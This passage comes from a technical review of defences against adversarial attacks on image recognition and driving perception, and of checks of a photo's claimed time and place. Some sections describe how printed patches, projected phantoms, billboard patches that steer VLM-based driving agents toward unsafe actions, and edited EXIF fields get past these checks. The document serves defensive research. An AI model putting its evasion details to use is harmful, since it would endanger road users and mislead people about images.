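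The dataset also favours context checks because the replacement objects were random. 88% of the unanimous pictures were out of context, but someone trying to deceive people would rarely add an object as out of place as a cow in a kitchen. Newer image generators may make such objects even rarer. The stronger generators that Yang and colleagues tried tended to produce realistic images and were less able to produce objects that didn't suit the scene.

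Another experiment in the paper shows that a scene only loosely limits what it contains. Yang and colleagues trained a model to guess which of COCO's 80 classes had originally occupied a covered area. Its first guess was right 16.3% of the time, and the correct class was among its first five guesses 42.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 1.25% and 6.25%, so the scene clearly helps. But the model usually missed the correct class even with five guesses, so a failed prediction is weak evidence that anyone has altered the picture.

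### When the judge relies on context too

A VLM has to recognise an object before it can check whether the object fits the scene, and the scene can interfere with that recognition. Li, Ling and colleagues tested VLMs with questions about unexpected objects in the ORIC benchmark. They found that GPT-5 reported an object as present in 42% of cases, when the true share was half, so it missed objects that were present more often than it reported objects that were absent.

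Training can reduce the problem. Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct further on 600 examples of this kind, and its performance improved on ORIC and two other benchmarks. It is less clear whether the improvement would extend to images designed to mislead the model.

Some recent work uses VLMs to detect adversarial images without asking about the scene. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) uses retrieval rather than training a detector, giving a model relevant stored material along with the question. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) record how strongly a CLIP-style model matches an image to each of many general text prompts. An attack may leave the top answer plausible but disturb the wider pattern of matches, or make that pattern unstable when the image changes slightly. They train a small classifier to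 recognise these signs and leave the VLM unchanged.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report strong results on the kinds of attack the classifier was trained on, and weaker but still substantial results on new kinds. Because their method looks for the effects of altered pixels, it could in principle catch a bus that an attack had turned into a car, a case SCENE-BERT missed. The method has no obvious way to catch the stop sign on the billboard, because those pixels accurately record the scene.

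## Checking across time, viewpoints and sensors

A stop sign printed on a billboard can look exactly like a real one in a single photograph, but a second photograph from closer up may tell them apart. In a simple camera model, an object of real width W at distance Z appears w pixels wide:

w = fW / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a real sign 0.75 m wide at 30 m and a printed sign 3 m wide at 120 m are both 25 pixels wide. After the car drives 10 m towards them, the real sign is 37.5 pixels wide and the printed one about 27.

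Fakes are harder to pass off when a system measures them repeatedly or with different sensors, because they must match the real object in every measurement. A projected pedestrian, for example, has to grow at the right rate as the camera approaches, reflect light as skin and clothes do, and return laser pulses from the height of a person. But these checks can't expose a false label if an object that fits the label would give the same results. If stickers cause a system to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the checks won't reveal the error, because both kinds of sign move, grow and return pulses in the same way.

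### Predicting one frame from earlier ones

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) checks whether a model gives consistent answers from one video frame to the next. It first estimates the optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture has moved since an earlier frame. It then shifts the earlier frame's pixels by that amount, with a little random noise, to predict the current frame. It runs the model on both the predicted and the real frame and flags the real one if the outputs differ too much.

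For object detectors, the comparison uses IoU, here the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If p₁ to p_N are the boxes in the predicted frame and t_j are those in the real frame, the score is:

consistency = (1/N) Σ_i max_j IoU(p_i, t_j)

Suppose the predicted frame has two cars. One matches a box in the real frame with an overlap of 0.9, and an attack has hidden the other, so its overlap is 0. The score is 0.45. The formula ignores labels, so an attack that relabelled a car as a person without moving its box wouldn't lower the score. An invented object wouldn't lower it either, because it has no box in the predicted frame.

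The check works well against the attacks that Xiao and colleagues used, which changed pixels slightly in recorded video. The ROC-AUC for object detection was between 0.97 and 1, even when the attacker had altered the earlier frames too. The check presumably works because the attacker tunes each change to the exact pixels of one frame, so the change loses its effect when the pixels shift. Stronger changes were harder to detect. With one earlier frame, the AUC fell from 0.983 when pixels could change by 2 steps out of 255 to 0.835 when they could change by 32. With five earlier frames, it fell only from 0.999 to 0.952.

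Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that aimed to fool the model on the real and predicted frames at once, and detection hardly changed. However, *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) objects that the method works only against small pixel changes. A printed patch moves with the object it is stuck to, so the optical flow carries it into the predicted frame, where it can fool the model again. The paper cites no test of this, but the objection is serious for road use, where a patch is a more realistic attack than editing every frame of a car's video.

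### Does the object move like its label?

Man and colleagues built a different check, PercepGuard, which classifies an object by its track instead of its pixels. The track is the sequence of boxes that the detector and tracker have drawn around the object, each described by its height, its width and the horizontal and vertical position of its centre. A recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary as each new box arrives, predicts the object's class from the track. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

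A track can contradict a label. Suppose a car is travelling at 18 m/s (about 40 mph) and its detector reports a person in the lane ahead, in a box 85 pixels tall. If f is 1,000 and the person is 1.7 m tall, the formula above gives a distance of 20 m. One second later, a person standing still would be only 2 m away and 850 pixels tall, but the box is in the same place and still 85 pixels tall. Since the box hasn't grown, the distance hasn't changed, so the "person" must also have travelled 18 m in that second. No human can run that fast, but a vehicle could. The result doesn't depend on the assumed height, because a box of constant size means a constant distance whatever the object is.

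PercepGuard learns from examples what tracks of cars and people look like, rather than carrying out this calculation explicitly. The basic version doesn't know the speed of its own car, and a person standing in front of a stationary car also produces a steady box. An attacker therefore only needs to make the box tall and narrow to fool it. Man and colleagues built a second version that also receives the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object.

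On recorded American driving videos, the basic version wrongly flagged 5% of genuine tracks. It caught over 99% of attacks that got a car classified as a person when the attacker ignored the check, and 86% to 99% when the attacker tried to evade it, depending on patch size. In the CARLA simulator, the version with both speeds caught 99% of evasive attacks that used the largest patch, with about 8% false alarms. Knowing the speeds didn't reduce false alarms; they are useful mainly because they are hard for the attacker to match.

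At a 5% false positive rate, a car that passes 200 objects would get about ten false alarms. If one track in 10,000 is under attack, only about one alarm in 500 is correct. Given those odds, Man and colleagues sensibly recommend that the planning software treat an alarm as a warning of an anomaly, not as an instruction to ignore the object.

In a parking garage and on a campus street, they also drove a truck with a screen on its back and shone a projector at the screen from the car behind. People drove both vehicles, and the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed the other two, in which the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

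PercepGuard can't distinguish classes that move alike, such as two kinds of traffic sign, or check an object that the detector has missed, since a missing object has no track. But it has an advantage over SCEME when a single frame is ambiguous. A "person" in the middle of the road could be a pedestrian crossing in front of a waiting car or a mislabelled truck, and only the motion shows which. Man and colleagues also fed SCEME's features to their network over five frames. The region features alone gave 97% accuracy on benign tracks, but every version that included the gates scored below 40%. This fits SCEME's own results, in which the region features contributed most.

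### Tests by other researchers

PercepGuard did less well when others tested it. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 on a test with 147 attacked tracks in which cars became pedestrians. If the test also had an equal number of unattacked tracks and the usual 5% false alarm rate, the score would imply a recall of about 67%. This is weak evidence of a general failure, because the researchers were comparing PercepGuard with their own defence and found the test tracks hard to make.

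Two other studies used attacks that avoid what PercepGuard looks for. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that leaves an object's label unchanged but shifts its box slightly, so that a self-driving car mispredicts where the object will go. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes, as expected, since a car whose box has shifted slightly still moves like a car. *FlyTrap* (2025) challenges PercepGuard more directly, with an attack on camera systems that follow a chosen target. The attack is designed to keep the false boxes consistent over time. PercepGuard caught 2.8% of these attacks but flags 5% of honest tracks by mistake, so if both rates held in the same setting, an alarm would be slight evidence that the input was honest.

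Several members of the PercepGuard team have since developed *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), which checks how an object moves and also whether it has the parts its label implies, such as limbs for a person. They report that an attacker who knows about the check needs changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers. This makes attacks much more conspicuous but doesn't rule them out.

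### Recognising a projected figure

A projector can cast an image of a pedestrian on the road or a stop sign on a wall without altering any object. In one demonstration from around 2020, a Tesla Model X on a closed road braked from 18 mph to 14 mph as it approached a projected pedestrian. In another, the car stopped for a stop sign that appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen. The car's radar and ultrasonic sensors didn't prevent either mistake. The tests used older cars and software, so they don't show how current cars would respond.

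The researchers behind the demonstrations designed a detector, GhostBusters, that tries to recognise such figures using only the camera. It sends each detected object to four small neural networks, each trained to judge one property:

- light: a projection adds light to a surface, so it can be brighter than a real object would be;
- surface: the texture of asphalt or brick may show through;
- depth: the figure is as flat as whatever it falls on;
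- context: a real sign has a pole and a sensible position, which a sign in the middle of an advertisement lacks.

GhostBusters then combines the four results. It splits the task up because a single network might come to rely on one feature, and an attacker would then only have to imitate that feature. The context network works somewhat like the scene checks for single images, but it provides only one of the four results.

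In tests on images, the detector had an AUC above 0.99 and caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. There were no false alarms partly because the designers set the threshold at the point where it flagged no genuine image in the test. A check that makes no false alarms on n genuine images could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 images, that would be one in 1,000, which could make the check a nuisance on a road with many signs. A solid fake, such as a cardboard pedestrian, would also give two of the detector's four networks little to detect, because it has real depth and an ordinary surface.

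### Combining motion, texture and interaction

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses more kinds of physical evidence than PercepGuard and is meant to correct wrong labels as well as detect them. It first converts the camera's two-dimensional boxes into three-dimensional positions and sizes, and estimates each object's speed and acceleration. It then classifies each object by its texture, its motion and how other objects behave around it, such as vehicles slowing down at a stop sign.

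A conditional random field combines the evidence. This is a graph in which each object is a node and each interaction is a link. In outline, it looks for the set of labels y with the lowest total cost:

cost(y) = Σ_i [texture_i(y_i) + motion_i(y_i)] + Σ_ij interaction_ij(y_i, y_j)

PhySense gives each kind of evidence a score that is higher the worse it fits a label, and learns how much weight to give each kind for each class. Suppose a detector calls a stop sign a speed limit sign. With invented scores, texture slightly favours the wrong label, at 0.8 against 1.0 for the stop sign. Motion adds 0.5 to both, since neither kind of sign moves. But the cars ahead have all stopped at the sign, which adds 0.2 for a stop sign and 2.0 for a speed limit sign. The totals are 1.7 for the stop sign and 3.3 for the speed limit sign, so PhySense would flag the detector's label and suggest the right one.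 On an empty road, there would be no cars to provide the deciding evidence.

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two driving datasets, in CARLA and in real drives with a Tesla Model 3, using printed, displayed and projected patterns. They report that it detected and corrected over 99% of misclassified objects, but did slightly worse when objects were partly hidden. They also tested it against attackers who knew about the defence, and concluded that it makes attacks much harder but is "not bulletproof". To save time, PhySense reuses labels from earlier frames on which it and the detector agreed, so an attack that fooled both at first might be harder to detect later.

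### Camera, lidar, radar and map

A second instrument provides a more independent estimate than a second frame from the same camera, because it measures something different:

- A camera measures colour, shape and direction. It has to infer distance.
- Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the time t they take to return, d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. An echo after 133 nanoseconds comes from 20 m away.
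- Radar does the same with radio waves, and also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency.
- A stored map gives the lanes, signs and speed limits that somebody recorded at the car's position earlier.

Cars usually fuse these measurements into one picture of the road. A consistency check compares them before fusion has averaged the disagreement away. If two instruments give estimates a and b of the same quantity, with typical errors σ_a and σ_b, a standard score is:

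z = |a − b| / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)

If the camera puts a pedestrian at 22 ± 2 m and lidar measures 19 ± 0.1 m, z is 1.5. Sensors that nobody has tampered with would differ by that much fairly often. In the earlier example of the "person" who moves like a car, a pedestrian standing in the road would approach at 18 m/s. If the radar measures 0 m/s and the combined error is about 1 m/s, z is 18, so either the label is wrong or the person isn't standing still.

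An object that one sensor misses altogether needs a different score, such as the number of lidar echoes compared with the number expected. If a lidar's beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, a person 20 m away should return about 85 echoes, so getting none would be strong evidence of a projection. At 100 m, the expected number is only three or four, and getting no echoes from a real pedestrian would be much less surprising.

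Some checks combine sensors with time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a check for fake cars that an attacker creates by sending pulses into a lidar. It uses objects' earlier motion to predict where they should be, then compares this with what the lidar detects. It had a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% for cars, but its designers left smaller objects to future work. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) also uses consistency over space and time to detect sensor spoofing. *Securing Platooning Vehicles* presents Shared Reality, which checks, on a small custom vehicle platform, that different sensors detect the same physical surroundings. *AD²* (2026) uses only cameras. It trains a model to recognise how three overlapping camera views normally agree with each other and from one moment to the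 next.

An attacker may be able to falsify the second sensor too. Man and colleagues simulated attackers who could control several of PercepGuard's inputs at once:

| Inputs the attacker controls | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.7% |

Losing the lidar hardly matters, because PercepGuard uses it only for relative speed, which can already be inferred from the changing size of the box. Losing the car's own speed matters more, because it can't be inferred from the boxes. When an attacker controls all three inputs, the check does worse than the 86% it achieved from boxes alone. This case is unlikely, because it requires synchronising three attacks, and the known attack on speed sensors needs equipment within a few centimetres of the car. But it shows that adding context can weaken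 a check when the context is false.

### Honest disagreement between sensors

Sensors and maps can also disagree without an attack. If a camera and a lidar are misaligned by 1°, their positions for an object 50 m away differ by 0.87 m, which is more than the width of a person. If their clocks differ by a tenth of a second, a car passing at 18 m/s appears in two places 1.8 m apart. The z score handles such errors poorly because it treats them as random, while a loose mounting bracket shifts every measurement in the same direction. A larger error allowance would prevent false alarms from these errors but also let larger manipulations go undetected.

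Occlusion causes sensors to disagree even when they all work perfectly. A lidar on the roof may see over a parked car that blocks the view of a camera behind the windscreen. A fair check has to account for what each sensor should be able to see before treating a missing object as suspicious.

Man and colleagues suggest using road layout and speed limits from maps as additional context, but they didn't test this. Maps go out of date, and roadworks change the road overnight, so genuine signs can be missing from the map. Projected signs are never on it. If 1% of genuine signs were missing and one sign in 10,000 were a projection, a million signs would produce about 10,000 genuine mismatches and 100 false signs, so only about 1% of mismatches would be attacks. The genuine mismatches would include temporary stop signs and lower speed limits at roadworks, which a car particularly needs to obey.

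Ignoring a real pedestrian can kill someone, while braking for a projected one is usually less serious, though it can cause a crash on a fast road. The GhostBusters researchers concluded that the cars they studied relied on the camera when the sensors disagreed, to avoid missing a pedestrian. That would explain why radar didn't stop the Tesla from braking. A second sensor protects against false objects only if the car is designed to act on the disagreement.

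### Where the checks were tested and how long they take

Most of the evidence comes from recordings and simulators. Even the road tests involved few places and vehicles.

| Check | Tested on | Added delay or computation |
|---|---|---|
| AdvIT | Recorded video with digital changes | 0.03 to 0.4 seconds |
| PercepGuard | Recorded video, CARLA, and recordings of staged road attacks | At least five frames |
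| GhostBusters | Images; the attacks also took place on closed roads | Four small networks for each object |
| PhySense | Recorded data, CARLA and real drives | Designed to run in real time; changed the car's path by under 3 cm on each axis |
| Lidar motion check (2021) | Prototype for detecting false cars | 41 checks a second, or about 0.024 seconds each |

At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car travels 12 m in 0.4 seconds. Man and colleagues put PercepGuard's delay at 0.17 seconds, or 5 m, by assuming a camera that takes 30 frames a second. But the recordings in which five frames were enough had only five frames a second, so those frames spanned 0.8 seconds, or 24 m at that speed. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, and the network might need more frames to tell a car from a person. Yu and colleagues found their first version of PhySense much too slow and had to divide the work among processor cores.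 They measured the 3 cm by comparing repeated drives with and without the defence, so it shows that the defence doesn't disturb normal driving, not how fast it reacts to an attack.

### Driving systems built on vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model (VLM) to describe the road and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these systems (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in the CARLA driving simulator. Adversarial patterns were placed on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard, where a human driver would see them as odd advertisements. The systems recommended the attacker's unsafe action in about three-quarters of the frames, compared with 4% to 6% normally.

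The mistakes also persisted from frame to frame. Fernandez and colleagues took 8 to 12 frames from each approach, half a second apart, and found that the longest unbroken run of unsafe recommendations averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, or more than three seconds. The high error rate explains part of this. If each frame independently had a 75% chance of an error, the longest run in ten frames would still average about five.

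They conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop these attacks. They didn't test such a rule, but simple arithmetic supports their conclusion. A majority vote helps only if a single frame is more likely to be right than wrong. If each frame had an independent 75% chance of error, a vote over five frames would choose the unsafe action about 90% of the time. This doesn't show that every check over time would fail. The three systems used a single camera, and nobody compared their answers with an object's track or a lidar echo. The three are also research systems built on smaller models than today's leading VLMs, so the error rates may not apply to newer systems.

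Persistence is also a problem for checks that look for a sudden change. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a language model checks seven frames of detector output. In one example, the detector reports a stop sign in the first three frames and a speed limit sign from the fourth, and the language model detects the inconsistency. If someone puts stickers on a sign before the car arrives, there may be no correct frame to compare with. The language model also detected an attack that relabelled the car in front as a stop sign, but that mistake was visible from the context as well as from the change.

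An attack can produce false motion that is consistent over time. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a vehicle with a fixed pattern that affects the detector differently depending on the viewing angle. As another car passes, the detected box drifts smoothly, as if the vehicle were moving differently, and the driving software brakes unnecessarily. A check for sudden jumps would miss this. The study suggests that sensor fusion and consistency checks would reduce the danger without removing it, though its experiments used public datasets, not cars on roads.

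Current defences for driving VLMs offer modest improvements. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for large reconstruction errors, as SCEME does, but in blocks of the image. If the errors are concentrated in one place, the system greys out that area. If they are spread across the image and the picture no longer matches the instruction, it adds words to the instruction meant to redirect the VLM's attention. NutVLM scored an F1 of 73.94% on one benchmark of attacks. On average, it improved the models' results by 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against changes to the whole image. The headline improvement of 4.89% equals the sum of the two, so it probably overstates the benefit against any one attack.

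## Checking an image against its recorded time, place and camera

Unlike an image from a car's camera, a photograph posted online usually comes without neighbouring frames or a lidar scan to compare it with. However, its file may record the time, place and camera used. All three affect the pixels, because time and place determine the sun's position, season and climate change the vegetation, and each camera model processes light differently. A check can therefore estimate one of these facts from the picture and compare the result with the record.

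### What EXIF and IPTC fields contain

A camera writes EXIF fields when it saves a picture, and editing software may change or add to them. *EXIF as Language* (Zheng, Shrivastava and Owens, 2023) lists common fields and their values in a large collection of Flickr photographs. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) also mentions GPS coordinates and a field for the flash.

| Field | Example | What it can be compared with |
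|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 2013:03:28 04:20:46 | Shadows, daylight, vegetation |
| GPS latitude and longitude | 40.0, −105.3 | Buildings, landscape, height of the sun |
| Camera model | NIKON D90 | Noise and compression in the pixels |
| Exposure time, aperture, ISO | 1/60 s, F2.8, 400 | Brightness of the scene |
| Software | Adobe Photoshop | Traces of editing |

IPTC (International Press Telecommunications Council) fields mostly hold information that people want to attach to a picture, such as its caption, creator, credit line and copyright. News agencies, picture libraries, photographers, editing software and AI image generators write them. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) describes 66 fields. One of them, Digital Source Type, records whether a picture came from a camera or a generative model, and Google and Meta read it when deciding whether to label a picture as AI-generated.

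Someone who changes only the date may leave other fields that contradict it. For example, the exposure settings show roughly how bright the scene was. Photographers express this as an exposure value:

EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(S / 100)

where N is the aperture number, t is the exposure time in seconds and S is the ISO sensitivity. Each extra unit means twice as much light. A typical setting for a sunlit scene is f/16, 1/100 s and ISO 100, which gives an EV of 14.6. A photograph taken at f/1.8, 1/15 s and ISO 1600 has an EV of 1.6, which suits a scene about 8,000 times darker. If the recorded time is noon and the place is an open street, something is probably wrong.

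A careful forger can edit the exposure fields too. EXIF and IPTC fields are unsigned, unlike the signed records that some newer devices add. Rijo points out that a single command in ExifTool, a free program, can write or delete the AI label without leaving any record of the change in the file.

Displaying a photograph's EXIF fields can spread a false claim. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes an attacker who changes the EXIF date of a genuine photograph, for instance to make a past catastrophe look current. A verification tool that reads the fields would show the false date. A tool that shows only watermarks and signed records would avoid this, but it would have no date to show for the photograph.

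Many pictures posted in good faith also lack useful metadata, because social networks commonly remove it on upload. *What Time Tells Us* (2025) reports that when photographs from social networks do have metadata, it is often inaccurate or in the wrong time zone. A missing or slightly wrong time is therefore weak evidence of deception. The checks below can still use a time and place that the person who posted the picture gave.

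### Where the sun should be

The sun's position is the most precise clue to the time in many outdoor photographs, because astronomers can calculate it for any moment and place. Its height above the horizon is given by:

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

- h is the sun's altitude, the angle between the sun and the horizon.
- φ is the latitude of the place, positive north of the equator.
- δ is the sun's declination, the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. It depends on the date and ranges from about −23.4° in December to 23.4° in June.
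- H is the hour angle, which is 0° at solar noon, when the sun is highest, and grows by 15° an hour. It is negative in the morning.

Solar noon is rarely at 12:00 on the clock. Converting clock time to solar time requires a correction of four minutes for each degree of longitude from the time zone's reference meridian, a seasonal correction of up to about a quarter of an hour, and often another hour for summer time.

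An upright post of height L on level ground casts a shadow of length L / tan h. At latitude 40° on an equinox, δ is 0, so the formula reduces to sin h = cos 40° cos H. At solar noon, sin h is 0.766, so h is 50° and a 1 m post casts a shadow about 0.84 m long. Four hours later, H is 60° and sin h is 0.383, so h is 22.5° and the shadow is about 2.4 m long.

Four hours before noon, H is −60°. Its cosine is the same, so the shadow is also 2.4 m long, and its length can't distinguish 8:00 from 16:00. Its direction can. The sun's direction A, measured from south and positive towards the west, is given by:

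tan A = sin H / (sin φ cos H − cos φ tan δ)

| Solar time | Sun's altitude | Shadow of a 1 m post | Shadow's direction, clockwise from north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 22.5° | 2.41 m | 290° (roughly west-northwest) |
| 12:00 | 50° | 0.84 m | 0° (north) |
| 16:00 | 22.5° | 2.41 m | 70° (roughly east-northeast) |

Around noon, the sun's direction is also more sensitive to the time than its height is. Between 12:00 and 13:00 in this example, the sun sinks by 2.3° but moves 22.6° towards the west.

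A shadow's length and direction together still can't distinguish some dates. The sun has almost the same declination on 20 April and 23 August, so it follows almost the same path across the sky on both days. It also follows nearly the same path on the same date every year. An old photograph presented as new will therefore pass this check if it was taken at the right hour and time of year, and old photographs are among the most common kinds of out-of-context image.

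### Measuring the sun from one shadow

Perspective distorts the lengths in a photograph, so the ratio of a post's height to its shadow's length in pixels can't be used directly to find the sun's altitude. Suppose a level camera is 1.6 m above flat ground and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The foot of a post is 320 pixels below the horizon line, which puts it 1,000 × 1.6 / 320 = 5 m away. The tip of its shadow, directly behind it, is 200 pixels below the horizon, which puts it 8 m away, so the shadow is 3 m long. The top of the post is 120 pixels below the horizon, which makes the post 1 m tall. The sun's altitude is therefore about 18°. Using the pixel lengths, 200 for the post and 120 for the shadow, would give 59°.

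*Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2018) presents ImageGuard, a check that does this calculation for cameras tilted up or down. It needs the positions in the image of an upright object's top, its foot and the tip of its shadow, along with the camera's focal length and tilt. It doesn't need the camera's height above the ground, because a higher camera would scale the object and shadow equally. To work out the shadow's compass direction, it also needs the direction the camera was facing, which some phones record.

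ImageGuard then calculates the sun's position again from the claimed time and place. If d_h is the difference between the two altitudes and d_A the difference between the two directions, the combined difference is:

d = √(d_A² + d_h²)

It accepts the claim only if d_h is at most 5° and d is at most 9.4°.

In one of Li, Qu and colleagues' examples, people shared a video of an explosion as footage from Xuzhou, China, on 15 June 2017. At the claimed time of 16:50, the sun would have been 29.1° above the horizon. The researchers had no camera data, so they estimated the focal length from the image and assumed the camera was tilted no more than 10° either way. From the shadows, they calculated that the sun was between 52° and 58° above the horizon. The video was actually from Baoding and dated from April.

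For a larger test, they used 200 smartphone photographs from 16 cities in China, the United States and Japan. They gave each photograph three false records, with a random time of day, a random date or a random latitude. ImageGuard correctly flagged 91.5% of the false records and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the true ones. (The paper treats genuine records as the positive class, so its "true positive rate" of 92.5% is the share of genuine records that passed.)

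In these results, a false time or place is about 12 times as likely to be flagged as a true one. If 10% of claimed times and places are false, 58% of flags would be correct, and if 1% are false, 11% would be. The real figures may be worse, because the researchers appear to have used the same photographs to choose the thresholds and to measure the results. Random times and dates are also easier to detect than the small changes a forger might make.

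Li, Qu and colleagues calculated the smallest changes that would exceed their thresholds in New York:

| True date | Time changed from 9:00 | Time changed from 12:00 | Date changed, photograph at 9:00 | Date changed, photograph at 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December | 40 minutes | 38 minutes | 33 days | 32 days |
| 21 March | 29 minutes | 26 minutes | 16 days | 13 days |
| 21 June | 27 minutes | 16 minutes | 48 days | 40 days |

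The check could detect a false location only if it were more than about 400 miles from the true one. These figures assume a perfect measurement of the shadow, so in practice the check won't catch every change beyond these limits. An honest mistake could also easily cause a flag. If a camera's owner forgot to set it to summer time, its clock would be an hour off, which exceeds every time limit in the table.

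### When the shadow check fails

The check needs sunlight, an upright object and a visible shadow on roughly level ground. According to Li, Qu and colleagues, sloping ground or a leaning object can shift the sun's estimated altitude by up to the angle of the slope or lean. A 5° slope, a gradient of about 9%, could therefore cause an altitude error as large as the check allows. Someone who can visit the place can measure the slope and correct for it. Small errors in marking the three points matter more when the object is far away, and the method works best within 10 m.

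The camera data are another weak point, since the focal length, tilt and compass direction may come from the same editable metadata as the time. In the example at latitude 40°, a forger who wanted to pass off an 8:00 photograph as one from 16:00 could add 139° to the recorded compass direction. The sun's altitude would already match the false time, and the altered compass direction would make the shadow's direction match too. An investigator could guard against this by working out the camera's direction from a map and recognisable buildings.

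A forger can also change the time and place together so that the sun's position stays the same. Li, Qu and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a forger usually wants to link the picture to a particular event and so can't freely choose the time and place. This argument is reasonable for news pictures, but weaker when the forger can pick a picture with suitable shadows from thousands of photographs.

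### A learned check of the month and hour

Many outdoor photographs have no usable shadow but still contain clues to the time, such as snow, bare trees and lit street lamps. Padilha, Salem and colleagues (2021), in *Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation*, trained a neural network to use them. It takes four inputs:

- the photograph;
- the claimed month and hour;
- the latitude and longitude;
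- a satellite view of the area, about 480 m across, which can date from any time.

The network turns each input into a list of 128 numbers, then combines the lists to estimate the probability that the claimed time is false. The location matters because snow in December is ordinary in Canada but suspicious in Argentina. The satellite view shows whether the surroundings are, for example, urban or rural.

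The researchers used a collection of more than 300,000 photographs from webcams and Flickr. They paired each photograph with its true time, then made a false pair by giving it the time of another photograph chosen at random. People take most photographs between 10:00 and 20:00, so the false times usually fell in that range too. This made the task harder and more realistic than it would have been if the false times had been picked from any hour of the day.

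Half of the test pairs were genuine, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The best versions of the network scored:

| Inputs, in addition to the photograph and claimed time | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.766 |
| Satellite view | 77.0% | 0.855 |
| Location | 78.7% | 0.873 |
| Location and satellite view | 80.5% | 0.880 |
| Both, with extra training on scene attributes | 81.1% | 0.885 |

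Knowing the location adds 11 percentage points, and the satellite view adds about two more. An earlier method scored 59.0% on the same test.

The scene attributes in the last row are 40 properties such as "snow", "night" and "lush". The network estimates them twice, once from the photograph alone and once from the location, satellite view and claimed time. This barely improves accuracy, but it helps explain why a photograph was flagged. For a night-time photograph from December with a claimed time of 7:00 in August, the second estimate described a sunny summer day. Padilha and colleagues also covered parts of photographs with grey patches to find out which areas affected the result. When they gave a night-time picture a daytime timestamp, the city lights had a strong effect.

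Accuracy on pictures from unknown sources is probably lower than 81.1%, because the training and test images came from the same webcams. When Padilha and colleagues tested the network only on images from cameras not used in training, accuracy fell to 67.9%. Beery and colleagues' camera-trap classifier also did much worse at new sites. Both networks had probably learned partly how particular places look.

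Tests with slightly wrong locations support this explanation. Moving the coordinates by 1°, which hardly changes the sun's position or the seasons, reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 66.3%, mostly because the network wrongly flagged genuine times. Padilha and colleagues then trained the network with inaccurate coordinates. Its accuracy with correct coordinates dropped to 75.9%, but stayed near that level when the coordinates were 15° off. This version seems more useful for social media, where locations are often approximate.

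The network also misses most small changes to the recorded time. It flagged fewer than 20% of times that were off by a single hour or month, but more than 75% of those that put a photograph in the wrong season or part of the day. Further training on small changes made the network considerably better at detecting them but reduced its overall accuracy to 77.8%.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the network flags genuine times. If it flagged genuine times at the same rate as it missed false ones, its false positive rate would be 18.9%, so flagging 20% of times changed by one hour would be hardly better than chance. For cameras outside the training data, the same assumption gives a recall of 67.9% and a false positive rate of 32.1%, for a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. Such a flag might help a fact-checker decide which picture to examine first, but it is too weak to support an accusation.

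The check also ignores the year. Padilha and colleagues give Fishwrap, a campaign that recycled news of past terror attacks, as an example of the problem. Their network could catch a summer picture reused in winter, but not one reused in the same month and hour a few years later.

### Weather records

Weather records can distinguish one year from another, because the same date may be wet one year and dry the next. In 2017, Chen, Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to estimate the temperature, humidity, weather and height of the sun from an outdoor photograph. They then compared the estimates with the records for the claimed time and place.

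A mismatch is usually more informative than a match. Suppose that 60% of days somewhere are sunny, and a network recognises a sunny day correctly 95% of the time. A sunny photograph with a random false date will conflict with the weather record about 40% of the time, while one with its genuine date will appear to conflict only when the network errs, which is 5% of the time. A mismatch is therefore about 8 times as likely with a false date as with a genuine one. The same ratio for a match is about 0.63, so a match should reduce suspicion only slightly. A match on a rare event such as a hailstorm would be much more useful, because few other dates would fit.

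Padilha and colleagues object that historical weather data may not exist for most locations. Weather conditions are also difficult to estimate from a picture. According to Li, Qu and colleagues, the 2017 study's estimate of the sun's altitude was more than 10° off for 45% of the test photographs. They give their own error as 2.98°, though they tested different photographs and chose scenes with clear shadows.

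### Newer estimates of time and place

Recent systems estimate when a photograph was taken instead of checking a claimed time. *GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) trains three networks that turn images, times and places into comparable lists of numbers, or embeddings. The system compares a photograph's embedding with those of many possible times and places and picks the closest time and the closest place.

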